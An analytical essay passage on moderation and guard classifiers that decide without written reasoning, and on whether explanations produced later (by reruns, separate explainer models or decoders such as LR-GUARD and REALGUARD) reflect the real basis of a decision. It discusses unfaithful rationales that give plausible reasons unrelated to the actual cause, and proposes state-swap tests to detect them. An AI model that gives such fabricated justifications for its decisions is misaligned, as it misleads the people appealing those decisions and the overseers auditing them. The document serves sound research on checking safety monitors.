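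### Appeals without a chain of thought

People contest many decisions without knowing the reasoning behind them. A parking ticket lists the street, the time and the rule, and a driver can contest it with a photograph of her permit without knowing what the officer was thinking. On this view, a platform can drop written rationales and still run a fair appeals process if it tells people which action it judged, when it happened and which rule it applied.

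Citing the rule is the simplest part. If the classification head gives a separate score for each rule, the notice can name the rule whose score led to the removal. That would be faithful but incomplete, and the author of the bus post would at least know that she had to respond to an accusation of using slurs rather than making threats. The platform could also mark the words that raised the score most.

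A counterfactual adds what would have changed the outcome. The notice might state that the post would have stayed up without the slur. The platform can verify this by running the classifier on the altered post, and DHRD is fast enough to test many alterations for each appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling in CK's case, also presents counterfactuals as suitable explanations.

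A true counterfactual can still mislead. Perhaps the bus post would also have passed if it had said "friend" instead of "driver". A platform that reported only this would draw the author's attention away from the slur, just as an unfaithful rationale would. Counterfactuals also suit credit scoring better than moderation. CK could have compared her refusal with the result for a different address or age. The bus post's author complains that the policy lets her quote the slur, and a version without it would be a different post.

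Human review offers a post's author more, because the reviewer can give new reasons that the author can dispute, regardless of how the classifier reached its decision. This works only if the reviewer does not defer to the classifier. Barez and colleagues warn that professionals who use unfaithful rationales to check an AI system's recommendations may trust it too much and miss its errors. Reviewers might therefore do better to read the post before any rationale.

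For the bus post, the rule, the highlighted slur and an accurate counterfactual would support the same appeal as a faithful rationale. People lose more when a decision depends on an interpretation. Suppose the author had written "The driver was late again. They always are," and the classifier removed the post because it took "they" to mean the driver's ethnic group. No single word breaks a rule, and a list of edits that would save the post might be long and uninformative. A rationale that read "the writer makes a generalisation about an ethnic group" would reveal the misreading, and she could answer that she meant bus drivers. Highlighting "they" would be a poor substitute for that rationale if the rationale reflected the classifier's actual basis for the decision.

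### What auditors and developers lose

Developers can search written rationales for signs of why a classifier makes mistakes, which they can't do with scores. If it removes quoted slurs, for example, they could check how often its rationales for those removals mention a quotation. The classifier would seem to recognise quotation and remove the posts anyway if many did, but it might not recognise quotation at all if none did. These faults need different fixes. With DHRD, developers would have to tell them apart by testing altered posts or examining the model's internal states.

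Unfaithful rationales can make this work harder. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that detects a cyclist, mistakes the cyclist for a static sign and reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification. Barez and colleagues also estimate that 17 of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that use chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models, so the risk may be widespread in that field.

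Auditors depend less on rationales than affected people do, because auditors can compare many decisions. An auditor could have found the loan model's rule without any written reasoning by comparing pairs of applications that differed only in nationality. The person whose bus post was removed can't make such comparisons, because they have only one decision and no access to the classifier.

Auditors need that access too, and EU law now provides some of it. The AI Omnibus allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order operators to give access to their systems and explain them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the office will supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms. It is uncertain how much this helps with moderation, because the office enforces the AI Act, and most of the Act's demanding duties apply to high-risk systems.

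The AI Omnibus also affects the model cards that Xu and colleagues propose. To report error rates by ethnicity, for example, a platform needs ethnicity data, which the GDPR strictly protects. The European Parliament and Council now allow companies to process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. The provision does not require them to look for bias, so a platform can still run DHRD without finding out whose posts it wrongly removes.

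## Can a classifier that decides without a rationale supply one on request?

A platform could save most of the cost of written rationales by producing them only on request. Suppose a fast classifier removes the bus post without writing a rationale, and the post's author asks why. The platform could classify the post again with reasoning turned on, ask a separate model to explain the removal, or decode an explanation from the internal states behind the original decision. All three methods can produce a readable rationale, but there is little evidence that any of them recovers the reason for the original decision.

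The platform also has to keep the exact text of the post and the version of the classifier that judged it. If it updates the classifier between the removal and the appeal, it may explain a decision that the old version would have made differently.

### Running the post again

An operator can get a rationale from the dual-mode guard model of Sreedhar and colleagues by turning on its written reasoning. DHRD could also produce one if the operator added the marker that opens a rationale and let the model continue. The rationale would draw on the same states for the post as the original label did. But the written answer at the end could differ from the classification head's label, as in *CLSGen*, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often that happens. With *LARF*, the operator would have to go back to a larger model, because the small model that ranks search results online has no reasoning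 head.

The rerun may reach the same label for a different reason. The fast mode might remove the bus post because of the slur, while the reasoning mode removes it because it classifies the post as an insult to the driver. The writer would then be told that the post was removed for insulting the driver, even though the original decision was based on the slur.

If the rerun gives a different label, its rationale supports a decision the platform didn't make. The platform shouldn't attach that rationale to the removal or ask the model for a new one to defend it. It shouldn't adopt the second label automatically either, since Sreedhar and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two modes on standard tests. A human reviewer should decide, preferably before seeing either result. The platform should tell the author that the two runs disagreed, because this supports her appeal.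 It can also count such cases so that, if many involve quoted slurs, its developers know where to look for a fault.

The two modes can be similarly accurate and still disagree on many posts. If there are only two labels and each mode labels 90% of posts correctly, they could disagree on between 0% and 20% of posts, depending on how much their errors overlap. Disagreement is probably more common among appealed decisions, since more of those should be borderline or mistaken.

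In reasoning mode, a classifier can also label the same example differently from one run to the next. Sreedhar and colleagues had a guard model reason about each example in a training set four times, and all four labels were correct for 85% of the examples. They treat examples with two or three correct labels as close to the model's decision boundary. The model may be less consistent on new posts than on examples like those it trained on.

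This variation would let a platform keep rerunning a post until it got a rationale for the label it wanted. If each independent rerun has a 30% chance of calling the bus post hateful, the chance that at least one of five does so is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

The resulting rationale might be fluent and specific, and the author could not know that four runs had cleared her. To prevent this, the platform should fix the number of reruns in advance and keep all the results.

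### Asking a separate model

A separate model can write an explanation for any classifier, including one that returns only a score. If the platform tells this model that the bus post was labeled hateful, the model will probably justify that label, much as a teacher model does with the label it receives. Without the label, it will judge the post itself and may reach a different answer from the classifier's.

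In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such an explainer to compare with their main system, a guard model that judges exchanges between users and AI assistants. The one-billion-parameter explainer read the exchange but not the guard's internal states or verdict. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, rated 83.75% of the explanations acceptable, meaning they fitted the exchange and gave enough support for a judgment. An explainer can therefore usually pass this test without any information about the decision it is supposed to explain.

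Such an explanation can still be useful as a guess to test. Suppose the explanation is that the bus post doesn't make the writer's disapproval clear. The platform can add a sentence of strong disapproval and run the fast classifier again. If the post still fails, unclear disapproval was probably not the problem. The platform can test explanations from reruns and decoders in the same way.

### How LR-GUARD reconstructs its reasoning

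Decoding is the only route intended to read the original decision itself. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-GUARD, a prompt guard model that decides first and can write out its reasoning later. Its teacher, ARBITER, writes three texts before it decides: the strongest harmless reading of the prompt, the strongest harmful reading, and a deliberation that weighs the two. For the bus post, the harmless reading might be that the writer quotes a slur to object to it, and the harmful reading that the writer wants to spread it.

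LR-GUARD replaces these texts with 32 latent tokens, eight for each reading and 16 for the deliberation. It adds the same 32 learned tokens after every prompt and computes their states in a single pass, whereas Coconut generates its latent tokens one after another. The states differ between prompts because each is computed from the prompt as well as the tokens before it. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by a short record that repeats the label and, for an unsafe prompt, quotes the offending words.

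The underlying language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stays fixed, and two sets of LoRA corrections, called adapters, do different jobs. The guard adapter makes the decision, and the reconstruction adapter writes the explanation. During training, the guard's states at each stage have to resemble the teacher's states for the corresponding text. If $h_i$ summarises the teacher's states for stage $i$ and $z_i$ summarises LR-GUARD's, the penalty is

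$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[1-\cos(h_i, z_i)\big].$$

Other penalties train the guard to match the teacher's label probabilities and predict the correct label. When the teacher's label is wrong, training drops the penalties for differing from the teacher's label probabilities and deliberation, and gives the penalty for differing from the teacher's two readings a quarter of its usual weight.

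The reconstruction adapter learns to write the teacher's texts from the guard's stored states for the instruction, the prompt and the latent tokens up to the chosen stage. Its errors also update the guard adapter and the latent tokens, so training encourages the guard to keep information that helps reproduce the text. After training, reconstruction happens only once the decision is final, so it cannot change the decision.

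The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe prompts, with each model tested on the collection it trained on.

| Test set | ARBITER, written reasoning | LR-GUARD, latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.23 | 88.00 |
| WildGuardMix | 89.10 | 88.87 |
| ToxicChat | 82.30 | 83.69 |

LR-GUARD's scores are averages over three training runs. Its gain on ToxicChat is more than three times the standard deviation between runs, while the other two differences are small enough to be noise. On datasets the models had not trained on, LR-GUARD did better than its teacher in four of six comparisons. It therefore seems about as accurate as ARBITER.

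It is also much faster. For one prompt at a time, LR-GUARD takes about 0.5 seconds without reconstruction and 2.8 seconds with it, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER. If one decision in 100 needed an explanation, the average would be

$$0.505 + 0.01 \times 2.295 \approx 0.53 \text{ seconds}.$$

LR-GUARD gives a verdict alone in 0.07 seconds, so writing the record takes up most of the half-second. Its speed advantage over ARBITER is smaller when it processes 50 prompts together. It then takes 0.06 seconds per prompt without reconstruction and 0.15 with it, compared with 0.66 for ARBITER.

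### Does the reconstructed text explain the decision?

Islam and colleagues call LR-GUARD explainable, and their main evidence is that its reconstructed texts resemble ARBITER's. The average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts' meaning ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. But this only compares LR-GUARD's explanations with another model's. LR-GUARD could reproduce ARBITER's argument about who used the slur in the bus post even if its own verdict depended only on the slur's presence.

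The similarity scores also need a baseline, but Islam and colleagues don't report how similar ARBITER's texts about two unrelated prompts are. Those might be fairly similar too, because all of ARBITER's texts serve the same three purposes and probably share a lot of phrasing.

A more serious problem is that the reconstruction adapter receives the prompt as well as the latent tokens. A capable language model trained on thousands of ARBITER's texts could probably write something similar from the prompt alone. To find out how much the latent tokens contribute, the team would need to train a second adapter without them and compare the results, but they don't report such a test.

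The training also limits which reasons the adapter can give. The adapter learns only from ARBITER's texts, which discuss what a prompt means and whether it is harmful. Suppose LR-GUARD had learned to flag prompts containing the word "bus" because of a chance correlation in its training data. ARBITER would have no basis for writing "this is unsafe because it mentions a bus", so the adapter would never learn to write that either. It would be more likely to give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

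Some mismatches may come from ARBITER's mistakes. Islam and colleagues don't mention excluding the examples that ARBITER mislabels from the reconstruction training. If the training includes them unchanged, the guard adapter learns the correct label for these examples while the reconstruction adapter learns to write a deliberation that supports the wrong one.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the latent tokens affect the decision. They replaced the states at all 32 tokens, in every layer, with states from another prompt that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. LR-GUARD generally became less confident in the correct label when the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label.

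The decision therefore responds to the latent states. But replacing them with states from a different prompt raised confidence, which suggests that they don't contain reasons specific to each prompt. A general signal for "safe" or "unsafe" would explain that result. Part of the rise may also come from how the team chose the replacements. They all came from correctly classified prompts, whereas the prompts receiving them could include some that LR-GUARD had misclassified.

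The experiment measured only the probability of the correct label. Islam and colleagues did not generate new explanations after replacing the states, so they can't say whether the explanations would have changed along with the label.

They also had one person compare LR-GUARD's reconstructed texts with ARBITER's for 100 WildGuardMix examples, half safe and half unsafe.

| What the annotator checked | Share of examples |
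|---|---|
| The harmless reading keeps the teacher's meaning | 89% |
| The harmful reading keeps the teacher's meaning | 95% |
| The deliberation keeps the teacher's meaning | 84% |
| All three keep the teacher's meaning | 72% |
| The deliberation agrees with LR-GUARD's label | 85% |

The last row is the only one that compares the explanation with LR-GUARD's own decision. In 15 of the 100 cases, the deliberation did not support the label it was supposed to explain. With only 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%. Only one annotator judged the texts, so it is unclear whether other people would have judged them the same way.

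A separate classifier could come close to 85% agreement without reading LR-GUARD's states. In one training run, LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 6.08% of safe WildGuardMix prompts and missed 13.40% of unsafe ones. Suppose a second classifier had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently. The two would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, so on a balanced sample the expected agreement is

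$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.9392^2+0.0608^2\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.8660^2+0.1340^2\big)\approx 83\%.$$

Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult prompts, which would raise agreement. So the human evaluation doesn't rule out an adapter that classifies the prompt itself and explains its own conclusion rather than the classifier's.

LR-GUARD's quoted words are a simpler kind of explanation. On WildGuardMix, they matched the words annotators had marked as unsafe with an F1 of 78.23, about the same as ARBITER's 78.12. This score measures how plausible the words are as an explanation. LR-GUARD writes them after its label, and Islam and colleagues don't report testing whether the label changes when those words are deleted from the input.

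### What the internal states add in REALGUARD

REALGUARD, which Islam and colleagues cite under its earlier name, LatentGuard, has the control that LR-GUARD lacks. Liu and colleagues started with GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes rationales before labeling whether a request is harmful, whether the assistant refused it, and whether the response is harmful. They then trained the model to replace the rationale for each of these three questions in turn with a latent state, as in Coconut. In use, the model takes up to six latent steps and stops earlier if it predicts that its reasoning is complete.

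A separate decoder, built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, writes the explanations from the exchange and the guard's latent states. Unlike in LR-GUARD, training the decoder does not update the guard, so any information the decoder finds in those states is not there to help it write. The guard may still not use that information, since some of it could be left over from the earlier training on rationales.

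The largest version, with eight billion parameters, averages 84.91 F1 on the three questions, compared with 83.95 for GuardReasoner. In batches of eight inputs, it takes about 57 milliseconds per decision and another 245 milliseconds to write an explanation, while GuardReasoner takes 792 milliseconds to write its rationale and labels.

Liu and colleagues then varied what the decoder could read. Qwen3.5-27B rated the explanations and also tried to work out the correct label from each one.

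| What the decoder reads | Acceptable explanations | F1 for recovering the label |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 83.75% | 82.25 |
| Exchange and latent states, 3B guard | 86.45% | 83.87 |
| Exchange and latent states, 8B guard | 87.73% | 83.86 |
| Latent states only, 3B guard | 38.13% | 81.42 |
| Latent states only, 8B guard | 58.95% | 82.07 |

Adding the latent states raised acceptability by 2.7 points for the smaller guard and 4.0 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that the states carry useful information about the decision. That may well be true, but most of the decoder's success comes from reading the exchange. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the comparison uses only one training run per version.

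When the decoder read only the latent states, its explanations still pointed to the correct label almost as often, but far fewer were acceptable. The states may contain the label but little of the evidence for it. For the bus post, they might indicate "hateful" but not whether the slur or a supposed attack on the driver was responsible. The label scores call for some caution because Qwen3.5-27B had access to the exchange as well as the explanation.

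Neither measure checks whether the explanation matches the guard's decision. Liu and colleagues compared the recovered label with the reference label, so if the guard wrongly removed the bus post and the decoder explained why the post was harmless, the explanation would score well on both measures but confuse a person appealing the removal.

Liu and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-27B's ratings with human judgments of 386 explanations, and the two agreed on whether the explanation was acceptable in 94.8% of cases. This supports using the ratings to measure whether explanations seem usable. They warn, however, that a useful explanation does not show that its stated reasons caused the decision, and that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision. In one of their examples, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and the assistant answers that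 it is not. The guard wrongly labelled the answer harmless, and the decoder explained the label by calling the answer factual information.

CoLaGuard, from *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026), does not offer explanations. It learns from GuardReasoner's training rationales but replaces them with exactly six latent steps. Its average F1 is 83.78, compared with 83.77 for a model that writes its reasoning, and it is about 13 times as fast. Islam and colleagues list it among the systems that nobody can audit at inference.

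Sai and colleagues acknowledge that biases inherited from the training rationales may be harder to detect when a model no longer writes its reasoning. A platform could try to add a decoder like REALGUARD's, but even a perfect account of CoLaGuard's latent steps might explain only part of a decision, because the same model still scored 80.92 without those steps. It seems to decide most cases correctly from the prompt and response alone, although removing steps it trained with may also change how it behaves.

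### Separating a recovered reason from a new justification

Researchers could settle much of this by changing the latent states and checking whether the decision and the explanation change together. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, ran a test of this kind on arithmetic. Their model, FLaRe, generates a compressed version of a solution, called a latent thought, and then writes an answer. For each problem, they made a twin by changing one number, then gave the model the original problem with the latent thought it had generated for the twin.

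When the model received the latent thought for a problem's twin in place of its own, its answer matched the twin's in 40% of cases after the first stage of training and 37% after the second. When the model wrote out its reasoning and received the twin's written reasoning instead, its answer matched in 97% of cases. Many of the failures with latent thoughts occurred because the thought for the twin was wrong. Among pairs where the model had solved both problems, its answer followed the substituted thought 91% of the time after the first stage and 76% after the second.

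Ouali and colleagues also decoded the substituted thoughts into text. Where the changed number affected an intermediate result, the text usually contained the twin's result. One version of their decoder writes the steps from the latent thought without access to the problem, so it cannot solve the problem again, which rules out the main alternative explanation for LR-GUARD's reconstructed texts.

The same method could work for moderation. A twin of the bus post might end "Everybody should be using that word." Researchers would run LR-GUARD on both posts, copy the twin's latent states into the run on the original, and record the label and the reconstructed text. The adapter should read the original post together with the twin's latent states, as it would if the guard had produced those states from the original.

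| Label after the swap | Text after the swap | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the twin's | Changes to the twin's | The decision and the explanation use the same states |
| Changes to the twin's | Still describes the original | The adapter writes a new justification from the post |
| Stays the same | Changes to the twin's | The adapter reads information that the decision does not depend on |
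| Stays the same | Still describes the original | Neither depends much on the latent states |

The first result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the states might hold only a general signal for "unsafe", and the adapter could invent reasons to fit it. Researchers would also need pairs of posts with the same label but different grounds. For example, one post might be acceptable because it quotes a slur in order to object to it, and another because friends are using the slur affectionately. Swapping the two posts' states should leave the label unchanged. If the adapter recovers grounds from the states, its explanation for the first post should switch from quotation to affection.

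That would show that the text reflects specific information in the states, but the guard might still base its decision on something else. To check, researchers could train a guard with a known fault, such as flagging any post that mentions a bus, and confirm the fault by removing the word from posts and checking that the label changes. They could then ask for explanations of posts the guard flagged for this reason. An explanation that cited the slur or the writer's attitude would be a new justification, even if it closely matched the teacher's reasoning.

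An adapter trained only on ARBITER's texts would probably fail, since those texts would never mention the fault. A fairer test would be to train the adapter on explanations of several guards with different known faults, including explanations that attribute a decision to an irrelevant word, and then try it on a guard with a fault it had not seen. A second adapter, trained the same way but without access to the latent states, would show how often the right cause could be guessed from the post alone.
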